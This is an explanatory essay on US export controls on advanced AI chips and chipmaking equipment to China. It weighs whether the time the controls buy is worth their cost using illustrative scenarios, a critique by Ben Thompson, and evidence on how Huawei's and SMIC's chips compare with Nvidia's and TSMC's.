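# The value of the time that AI chip export controls buy

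## What do the chip controls restrict, and what were they meant to achieve?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Two administrations have tightened these export controls, loosened them in places and tightened them again. Even people who agree that China is a serious rival disagree about whether the controls' benefits outweigh their drawbacks. One sceptical argument is roughly that the controls only delay China, because it is building its own chip industry, and that a delay is worthwhile only if something decisive happens in the meantime. Writers usually have in mind the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work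 as well as skilled people. Some look further ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across intellectual tasks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues the controls, has recently used "super intelligence" in another sense. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) applies the term to AI chips and servers already on the market, not to a system that outperforms people.

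### Chips, memory, machines and rented computing power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Both consist mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. AI chips suit this work because they perform many calculations at once, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The computing power available to a developer or a country, usually called compute, depends on how many of these chips it has and how good they are. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the models a country can build and how much it can use them.

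A government that wants to limit a rival's compute can block sales at several points in the supply chain, including finished chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. HBM is the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It is in short supply, and without enough of it a fast processor sits idle much of the time. The most important chipmaking equipment is the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, which China cannot buy. Blocking equipment sales slows the Chinese industry that would otherwise produce substitutes for the chips China is denied.

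Remote access means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Controls on shipping did not clearly cover this because the customer never owns or imports the hardware.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and items for making semiconductors, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Like most of the rules that followed, it was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments.

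In October 2023, BIS revised the chip and equipment rules and added names to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply without a licence. The revised chip rule took effect on 16 November and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China (National Law Review, 2023). BIS also extended the requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It left open whether a Chinese customer renting those chips from a foreign data centre counted as such an entity, and the question arose again three years later.

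On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two more rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) says the rules were meant to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing. The controls had covered chips and chipmaking machines from the start, and this round added high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, interpreted this as closing a potential loophole.

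The Biden administration issued two rules in January 2025, its last month, and they had very different fates. One dealt with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese firm barred from buying Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foundry abroad make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set out extra checks for foundries and companies that package and test chips.

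The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing tiers for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

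### The H200 licences

The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which the Blackwell generation had already overtaken.

BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026. It had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it reviews them case by case if the chip has a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures a chip's peak speed by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit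 operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the ceiling.

Coming in under the ceilings earns an applicant a review, not a licence. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will delay no US customer's order and divert no foundry capacity from US buyers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States;
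- the buyer will screen its own users, including anyone who rents the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The 50% cap means that China can receive at most one in three of the H200s going to the two countries. But the cap applies to each product separately, and American buyers can also get newer generations, so it does not fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

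The 25% payment is not in this rule. According to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the United States collects it as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the country on their way to China.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that not all of these were H200s. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then interim head, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, though Beijing had been restricting H200 imports for some time. In early December 2026 the licensing route still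 existed in law, but Nvidia had stopped using it.

### The remote-access rule

During the debate over H200 sales, Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips during the early 2020s, and a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review (2026) links the rise to data centres that served customers in China. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because it was a service and nothing was shipped to the user.

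It reversed that position on 16 November 2026 with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, which agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s or H200s that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch (*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). So do 334 Blackwell B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence, 26.9 million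 TPP per customer per year.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, because digitally linked data centres count as one. Sellers cannot easily plead ignorance either, because they have to collect evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, and if the operator will not supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knew. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to the companies in question have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

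To curb smuggling, the rule now also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports every month, according to a separate summary in the National Law Review (2026). Chinese designers also have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

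The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting chips there is not affected. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media, is exempt after a filing with BIS. The legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording already prohibited some of these arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had campaigned for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to prohibit such arrangements.

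### What Congress has done

By early December 2026 Congress was close to legislating on all of this but had not finished. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). A move began in July to add three other bills to the annual defence authorisation bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed gave it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

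The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would require US officials to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over what their toolmakers may sell to China, and then impose the restrictions on foreign firms directly. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current text would require them to get US permission instead. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a location tracker or be subject to another form of inventory monitoring.

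If the package becomes law, it will put into statute some limits that the Commerce Department now sets at its discretion. That discretion can matter a lot, as it did with the H200, when one agency rule turned a near-certain refusal into a possible sale.

### Two aims and two tests

Three weeks before the first rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind the policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this no longer suited the strategic situation. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which much else depends, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of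 Ukraine as proof that export restrictions could harm an adversary and in time weaken its forces.

The old aim and the new one require different evidence. Under the old sliding scale, the controls succeed if the gap stays above a fixed size, which anyone can check by comparing the best chips on each side. A rival's progress does no harm as long as the leader advances at the same pace. Under the new aim of the largest possible lead, the test is whether the gap is larger than it would have been without the controls. The size of the gap alone doesn't show this, and nobody can observe it directly.

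The two tests can easily disagree. Suppose China would be half a generation behind without controls and is one and a half generations behind with them. The controls have tripled the lead, which is a success by Sullivan's standard, but the lead is still short of the couple of generations that the sliding scale requires. Or suppose the gap would have been three generations without controls and is four with them. That is a gain by Sullivan's standard, but on the sliding scale the controls were unnecessary. Sullivan's standard also has no stopping point, since a lead can always be larger, and it does not specify how much the United States should give up to extend the lead further.

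Later policy has not kept to either aim. The January 2026 rule's conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much lower bar than the largest possible lead. In practice, the rule's effect was close to that of the old sliding scale, because by December 2026 Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which left the H200 two generations old. The resemblance is partly accidental, since the rule's performance ceilings are fixed and do not rise with new products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends chip sales on different grounds, arguing that they would keep China dependent on American technology, as The Korea Times reports in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). By that measure, a growing Chinese market share for Nvidia would be a success, although under Sullivan's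 aim the same sales would count as a leak.

Sullivan's formula also doesn't specify which technology the lead should be in or when it has to exist. He was talking about chips, but the argument about AGI concerns AI models, and a country can be well behind in chips and close in models. The timing matters at least as much. A control might widen the gap in 2027 but narrow it in 2035 by pushing China to build its own chip industry, so whether it has given the United States "as large of a lead as possible" depends on the year in which the lead is needed.

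## Why might the controls lose value over time, and when would that matter?

Sceptics treat the controls as a depreciating asset, meaning a restriction whose effect on the rival shrinks as the rival builds substitutes. Their argument has five premises, although most statements of it leave out one or two:

1. The controls delay China in getting compute but do not stop it.
2. China's own capacity to make AI chips grows, and grows fast enough to raise China's compute as a share of America's.
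3. The controls may speed up that growth, because Chinese firms that cannot buy Nvidia's chips turn to domestic ones and Beijing has more reason to subsidise them.
4. The controls have costs, such as lost sales for American firms.
5. A temporary lead in compute is worth little unless a decisive period begins while it lasts. A decisive period is a limited time in which being ahead in AI has effects that last after the lead is gone, and the usual candidate is the arrival of AGI.

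If all five hold, the controls are worth their cost only if a decisive period begins before their effect wears off.

If the controls merely delay China and China's share is rising, their benefit is temporary, but that doesn't mean they backfire. To show that they eventually leave the United States worse off, a sceptic must also show that they speed up China's chip industry by a large amount. Suppose the controls cause China to open a chip factory in 2030 instead of 2034. China gets that factory's output four years early, but it also goes without the Nvidia chips it would have bought. It comes out ahead only once the extra domestic output exceeds the missing imports.

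The claim that the controls' value depends entirely on AGI rests on the premise about temporary leads, which has nothing to do with chips. Someone who values five years of a weaker Chinese military for its own sake can agree with the sceptics about Chinese industry and still favour the controls.

The premise about China's growing capacity holds only if China's compute grows faster than America's. If China's compute doubled every year while America's grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of China's compute to America's would fall by a fifth each year.

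### Three paths for China's share

The same starting point can lead to quite different futures. The figures below, which are invented, show China's compute as a percentage of America's, first without controls and then on three possible paths with them.

| Year | No controls | Effect fades to nothing | China overshoots | Frontier keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 16% |
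| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 16% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 16% |

If the effect fades to nothing, China returns to the share of compute it would have had without the controls and stays there. From then on the controls cost money and achieve nothing, but the United States has lost no relative compute by trying them, and it had a larger lead for eight years.

If China overshoots, its compute passes the level it would have had without controls and keeps rising. The break-even date is when the two levels are equal, which here is in year 8. Until then, this path is identical to the one on which the controls' effect merely fades, so an observer who watched China climb from 10% to 40% could not tell from the climb alone whether it would stop at 50%.

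Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in February 2025 that if the economy keeps changing at the pace of the past 20 years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). He made an exception for the case in which AI transforms society within five or ten years. He expects that to happen, so he was not calling for repeal.

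Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the same programme, described how this could happen. China invests heavily in chipmaking and ends up with more capacity than the rest of the world. It then sells its chips everywhere, perhaps at subsidised prices. Meanwhile, Nvidia and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC have lost Chinese customers, so they have less money to develop their next generation of products. In this account, the controls hurt the United States because they speed up China's chipmaking and also slow down Nvidia and TSMC.

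Controls slow the leader only if nobody else buys what China would have bought, so this half of the argument is the more doubtful one. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites a SemiAnalysis article, co-written by Patel, which found that other customers made up for American toolmakers' lost sales within a few quarters and that the first 24 months of controls were among the best those companies had ever had. This is fairly strong evidence against immediate harm, but much weaker evidence about Lambert's worry, which concerns a time when Chinese suppliers compete for the same customers abroad.

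On the remaining path, China's industry grows quickly, but so does the American frontier. Suppose America's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and China always has what America had two years earlier. China then has 1 ÷ (2.5 × 2.5), or 16%, of America's compute for as long as both conditions hold. If America starts with 100 units and China with 16, two years later they have 625 and 100, so China's compute has grown more than sixfold but is still 16% of America's.

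This path depends heavily on how fast the leader's compute grows. With the same two-year lag, growth of 1.5-fold a year would leave China with 44% of the leader's compute, and growth of 4-fold would leave it with about 6%. So the controls could lose much of their value without any Chinese breakthrough, just because American companies were adding compute more slowly. Until that happens, though, the depreciation argument fails, because a constant two-year lag gives the United States the same advantage whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

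### How one assumption changes the verdict

Nobody knows when a decisive period would begin, if one is coming, so a government has to average over the possible dates. In the overshooting case, China starts with 10% of America's compute and gains 5 percentage points a year, while without controls it would stay at 50%. After *t* years, the controls hold China 40 − 5*t* points below where it would have been. This gap is 40 points at the start and falls to zero at break-even in year 8. By year 12, China is 20 points above where it would have been without controls.

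Now suppose the decisive period has the same chance of beginning in any year, given that it has not begun already. A mean wait of eight years corresponds to a chance of about 12% a year. The expected advantage is then

40 − 5 × (mean wait in years).

The expected advantage is +20 points if the mean wait is four years, 0 if it is eight, and −20 if it is twelve. Because the advantage falls in a straight line, any other spread of dates with the same mean would give the same result.

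The result at eight years is zero, despite a 63% chance that the decisive period begins before break-even, because the losses from late dates offset the gains from early ones. The controls can never be worth more than 40 points, but the losses have no limit, since in the formula China gains 5 points a year forever.

It is worth asking what happens if China's gain stops. Suppose its share rises to 70% in year 12 and then levels off, which still leaves it permanently 20 points above the no-controls level. The expected advantage becomes

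40 − 5*m* × (1 − *e*^(−12/*m*)),

where *m* is the mean wait and *e* is about 2.718. The next table compares this with the other cases, using 50% as the no-controls level throughout.

| China's share under the controls | Mean wait 4 years | Mean wait 8 years | Mean wait 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5 points a year for ever | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Stops rising in year 12, at 70% | +21 | +9 | +2 |
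| Stops rising in year 8, at 50% | +23 | +15 | +11 |
| Stays at 16% | +34 | +34 | +34 |

The top three rows barely differ for someone who expects AGI soon. But for someone with a mean wait of twelve years, the top two differ by 22 points and have opposite signs, even though they share a break-even date and are identical for the first twelve years. The mean wait at which the controls stop being worthwhile moves from eight years to just under fourteen.

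The total is negative because the straight line has China continuing to gain after it catches up. It puts China level with the United States in year 18 and at 160% of American compute in year 30. With a mean wait of twelve years, there is a 22% chance that the decisive period begins after year 18. Those later dates contribute about −24.5 points to the total, while all earlier dates together contribute about +4.5. A sceptic who relies on this calculation therefore needs to show that China would go on gaining long after catching up, which is a much stronger claim than that it will catch up.

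That claim has some basis. Patel points out that China already builds power supply and heavy industry on a larger scale than the United States, and that with enough chips it could build the world's largest data centre. If chips are the only thing holding China back, it might well keep gaining once it has plentiful domestic chips. But its demand for compute could level off, or American companies could respond by building more, and either would limit the gain.

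The example also counts every percentage point equally, which might be wrong. Suppose the United States needs at least three times China's compute for its lead to be decisive. Without controls it never has that much, and with them it does until about halfway through year 5. The chance that the decisive period begins before then is 69% if the mean wait is four years and 32% if it is twelve, and the controls never do any harm on this measure. If the United States only needs to be ahead, the controls bring no benefit, because it would have been ahead without them, and if China's share keeps rising indefinitely, they cause the United States to lose its lead after year 18. Whether the controls work in the overshooting case depends on how large a lead the United States needs and when it needs it.

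None of these figures includes the costs of the controls, so a small positive number such as +2 may not justify them.

### Controls that come too late

The example starts with the controls at full strength, but in practice a new rule takes time to affect AI systems. Sceptics can therefore argue that a control adopted now would come too late to matter if AGI is very near, and that if AGI is far off, Chinese investment and market incentives would weaken the control before AGI arrives.

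The delay before a rule affects a rival's AI depends heavily on what the rule covers. A developer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. A ban on chip sales should therefore begin to affect the rival's models after one to two and a half years, with two years a reasonable middle estimate. It affects inference sooner, because a company can run an existing model on new chips as soon as they work.

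Equipment controls take longer to affect AI developers, about five years in all. The rival's factories must first reach the point where they need the machines they can no longer buy. They then make fewer chips than they otherwise would have, and only after that do developers have fewer chips to train on. China, for example, lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the effect on its leading foundry, SMIC, was clear by about 2023. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fall in between.

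These delays reduce the value of a new control but don't eliminate it. In the earlier example, with a mean wait of four years and China's share rising forever, the 40-point advantage might appear only after a delay and then shrink. The expected advantage would then be the original 20 points multiplied by the chance that the decisive period has not begun by the time the advantage appears. That is about 12 points with a two-year delay and about 6 with a five-year delay.

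The sceptics' argument therefore leaves out the years in between. ICLE's brief omits them too. It contrasts transformative AI arriving within two or three years with its taking ten or more, and associates the shorter timeline with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. A new chip control has the most effect after it starts to constrain China and before China has replaced what it lost. That period could easily be three to nine years away.

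The objection that controls take effect too late also applies much more to new rules than to old ones. By this estimate, the chip controls of October 2022 had begun to affect Chinese models by 2024 or 2025, and the equipment controls of the same month should do so around 2027. For someone who expects AGI in 2029, the relevant question about chips is whether to lift the existing controls. Lifting them would take roughly the same one to two and a half years to help Chinese developers.

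The sceptics are right that "AGI is near" is a poor argument for chip and equipment controls together. A new equipment rule that took effect in early 2027, such as those the Match Act would require, would begin to affect AI models around 2032, which is too late for anyone who expects AGI by 2030. Such a person can defend chip controls on grounds of urgency but needs some other reason to tighten the equipment rules, whereas someone who expects AGI in the mid-2030s has a reason to want both.

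### Controls that wear out

Sceptics doubt that the controls can hold at all. They argue that AI chips are capital, and capital moves to wherever it earns the most. On this view, a sales ban works like a large tax, raising the price in China without cutting off supply. Smuggling continues as long as the price difference makes up for the risk, and enforcing the ban takes more effort every year. Cheap electricity can also offset some of the loss from using less efficient chips. A chip that needs four times as much power for the same work costs no more to run if power costs a quarter as much.

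The market for AI chips does not fit this description, which applies to markets where many sellers offer similar goods. One company sells EUV machines, and a single foundry makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a government has few firms to watch. Cheap power does not help a developer that cannot get enough chips. Controls can also work without stopping every sale, just as imperfect sanctions on Russian oil made Russia sell at a discount. If China obtains a few hundred thousand restricted chips while American companies buy millions, the gap is still large.

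Renting chips abroad was for a long time the best answer to this, but it was always an imperfect substitute. Large developers prefer to own their computing power or have exclusive use of it, because renting costs more over time and gives them less say in how the system is set up. A foreign provider's government can also cut off access, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 showed.

Even some supporters of the controls expect that after about 2035 China will have closed much of the gap in chipmaking. Others think the lack of EUV machines will hold China back well into the 2030s and perhaps beyond. If so, the moving-frontier path could last for decades.

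A lead in compute might also slow its own loss of value. If the country with more compute has better AI, and better AI helps engineers design chips and write software that uses them efficiently, then a lead of two or three years makes the next lead easier to get. This could happen without AI that improves itself explosively, but only if the gains stay with the country that made them, and chip designs and software techniques often spread.

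### Ben Thompson's objection

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is the best-known critic to make the long-run case against the controls. He made it in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that was competitive with OpenAI's o1. The chips DeepSeek could legally buy had slow connections between them, so its engineers found ways to get more out of them. Thompson thought that the early controls had led directly to this work, and that it would carry over to Huawei's chips. He accepted that the controls may help in the short term, because DeepSeek would have done even better with more compute. But he objected that the United States was giving China a reason to compete in chips and chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies dominated.

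A month later he proposed an alternative in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He argued that Washington should let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own designs made at TSMC, but close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

The combination makes sense because a chip ban can help Huawei, while an equipment ban hurts it. Nvidia's strongest protection is CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers use to program its chips and that works only on them. As long as Alibaba or ByteDance can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to pay for the long and tedious work of making Huawei's software good enough, but a chip ban gives them a reason. An equipment ban holds back the factories that Huawei would need. Thompson judged that SMIC could not progress beyond its existing 7-nanometre process until a Chinese supplier developed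 EUV machines.

But an equipment ban creates customers for Chinese toolmakers, just as a chip ban creates customers for Huawei. Thompson admitted this and accepted the risk. His position therefore depends on China finding it far harder to replace ASML's machines than Nvidia's chips. That is plausible, since China already makes usable AI chips and does not yet make EUV machines commercially. Because this is only a difference of degree, the depreciation argument still applies to his plan, with a later break-even date.

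His main reason for the plan was Taiwan. A war there would probably wreck TSMC's factories, which gives China a reason to avoid one as long as it depends on them. The United States has weakened that reason by cutting Chinese companies off, while its own AI industry has come to rely completely on TSMC. ICLE's brief separates two effects. China loses less from the destruction of the factories if it already cannot buy TSMC's best chips, but Washington could reverse that by allowing sales again. Once China has built its own advanced factories, it no longer needs TSMC, and no American decision can reverse that.

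Thompson's writing doesn't quite fit ICLE's presentation of him as the voice of the long-horizon view, in which AI develops slowly and the controls backfire. Writing in question-and-answer form in January 2025, he asked himself whether AGI was close and replied that it "definitely seems like it". In his February piece, he also argued that Beijing has more reason to act against Taiwan soon as the United States gets closer to AI with military value while China is shut out.

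If Thompson is right about that, an early decisive period increases both the harm and the benefit of the controls, and the rule that they help when AGI is near and backfire when it is far no longer holds. It is hard to judge how much weight this deserves, because it depends on how Chinese leaders weigh chips against everything else that would deter them from a war, and Thompson argues from incentives, without direct evidence of their thinking. Patel, who expects AI to matter soon, called a Chinese move on Taiwan "the big risk" of the controls.

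Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington had allowed the sales. This is only a partial test of Thompson's plan, because he wanted to offer the best chips and because China had by then spent three years preparing to do without them. Still, the United States cannot restore Chinese dependence unless Beijing agrees to it, and the longer the controls have been in force, the less reason Beijing has to agree.

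## How quickly is China's own chip industry catching up?

China's chip industry is growing quickly, but probably no faster than America's. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these chips will provide less than 4% as much compute as the chips Nvidia ships that year.

People use "catching up" for three different things:

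- Chinese firms' share of the AI chips sold in China;
- China's total compute;
- China's compute as a percentage of America's.

Chinese firms' share of their home market is rising very fast and China's total compute is growing fast, but its compute relative to America's seems to be flat or falling. The sceptics' premise is about relative compute, so Huawei pushing Nvidia out of China does little to support it.

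### Winning the home market while falling behind

The bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. China's gap with the United States could widen even as that share grows.

Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 units of compute in 2025, 40 from domestic firms, while American customers buy 1,000. Suppose also that over the next three years Chinese firms increase their output sixfold, foreign sales to China fall by more than half, and American purchases grow 2.5-fold a year. Worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown at that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

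| | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips bought in China | 40 | 240 |
| Foreign chips bought in China | 60 | 27 |
| Domestic share of China's market | 40% | 90% |
| All chips bought in China | 100 | 267 |
| All chips bought in America | 1,000 | 15,625 |
| China's purchases as a share of America's | 10% | 1.7% |

To keep China at 10% in this example, domestic firms would have to make about 38 times as much in 2028 as in 2025. The domestic share can also rise even if Chinese firms make no more chips. If all foreign sales stopped, the domestic share would rise to 100%, but China would have less compute than before.

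Chinese customers bought about four million AI chips in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Huawei 812,000, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2026) expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market that year, two years ahead of the UBS forecast. Its June forecast for AI servers was nearly 80%, according to Deng's (2026) *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. These forecasts define the market differently, and they depend heavily on what Washington and Beijing let Nvidia sell, which has changed several times in a year.

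### Huawei's chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR is for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of them this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The 950DT, due in the last quarter, has faster memory and suits both training and the stage of inference in which the model generates its answer.

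Both versions of the 950 can do about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950 is further behind Nvidia's current chips. In four-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, it can do 2,000 trillion operations a second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* reports that some industry analysts nevertheless regard the 950 as roughly comparable to the H200. Both views are defensible, because the 950 has built-in support for four-bit arithmetic and the H200 doesn't. A 950 working in four bits does about as many operations as an H200 working in eight, so a company whose model tolerates four-bit precision gets similar arithmetic performance from either chip. At eight bits, which is usually the minimum for training, the 950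 does half as many operations as the H200.

Price also helps Huawei. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Generating a model's answer often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, so Huawei comes closest to competing in inference.

The gap will probably not close soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI reached nearly the same figure in September 2026, but it relied on the same product plans, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

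Both forecasts also compare Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. But in September Huawei said its next-generation 960DT would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so if the 960DT arrives on time and in quantity, the gap in 2027 would be about 9-fold. That is smaller than the forecasts predict, but still larger than today's gap of nearly 7-fold.

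The lag is more stable when measured in years. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 should be the 970, which Huawei plans for late 2028, four years after the B200 came out. Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. Nvidia could still lose some of its lead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's chips has doubled every 1.43 years over the long run. Huawei has promised a faster pace, doubling every year or so from 2026 to 2028, but has yet to deliver it.

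Software widens the gap in practice. CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature, so developers get less of an Ascend chip's theoretical speed. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of its training. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, the first being by far the most expensive, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

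Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's new system links 8,192, but chips far apart in the network have to share connections that can become congested. Its performance depends on how well software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to check this.

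### Making the processors without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the 950's processors on a manufacturing process it calls N+3. The industry describes this as a 7-nanometre-class process, but such labels no longer correspond to any particular measurement, so transistor density is a better guide. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is also moving to denser processes. Epoch AI expects that TSMC will keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030 and that SMIC will not be able to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

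SMIC can get that far because older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, with each pass adding lines between the earlier ones. Every pass takes machine time and can be misaligned, so wafers cost more and a larger share of the chips fail. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of manufacturing to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. A decision in January to make more chips therefore has little effect until autumn.

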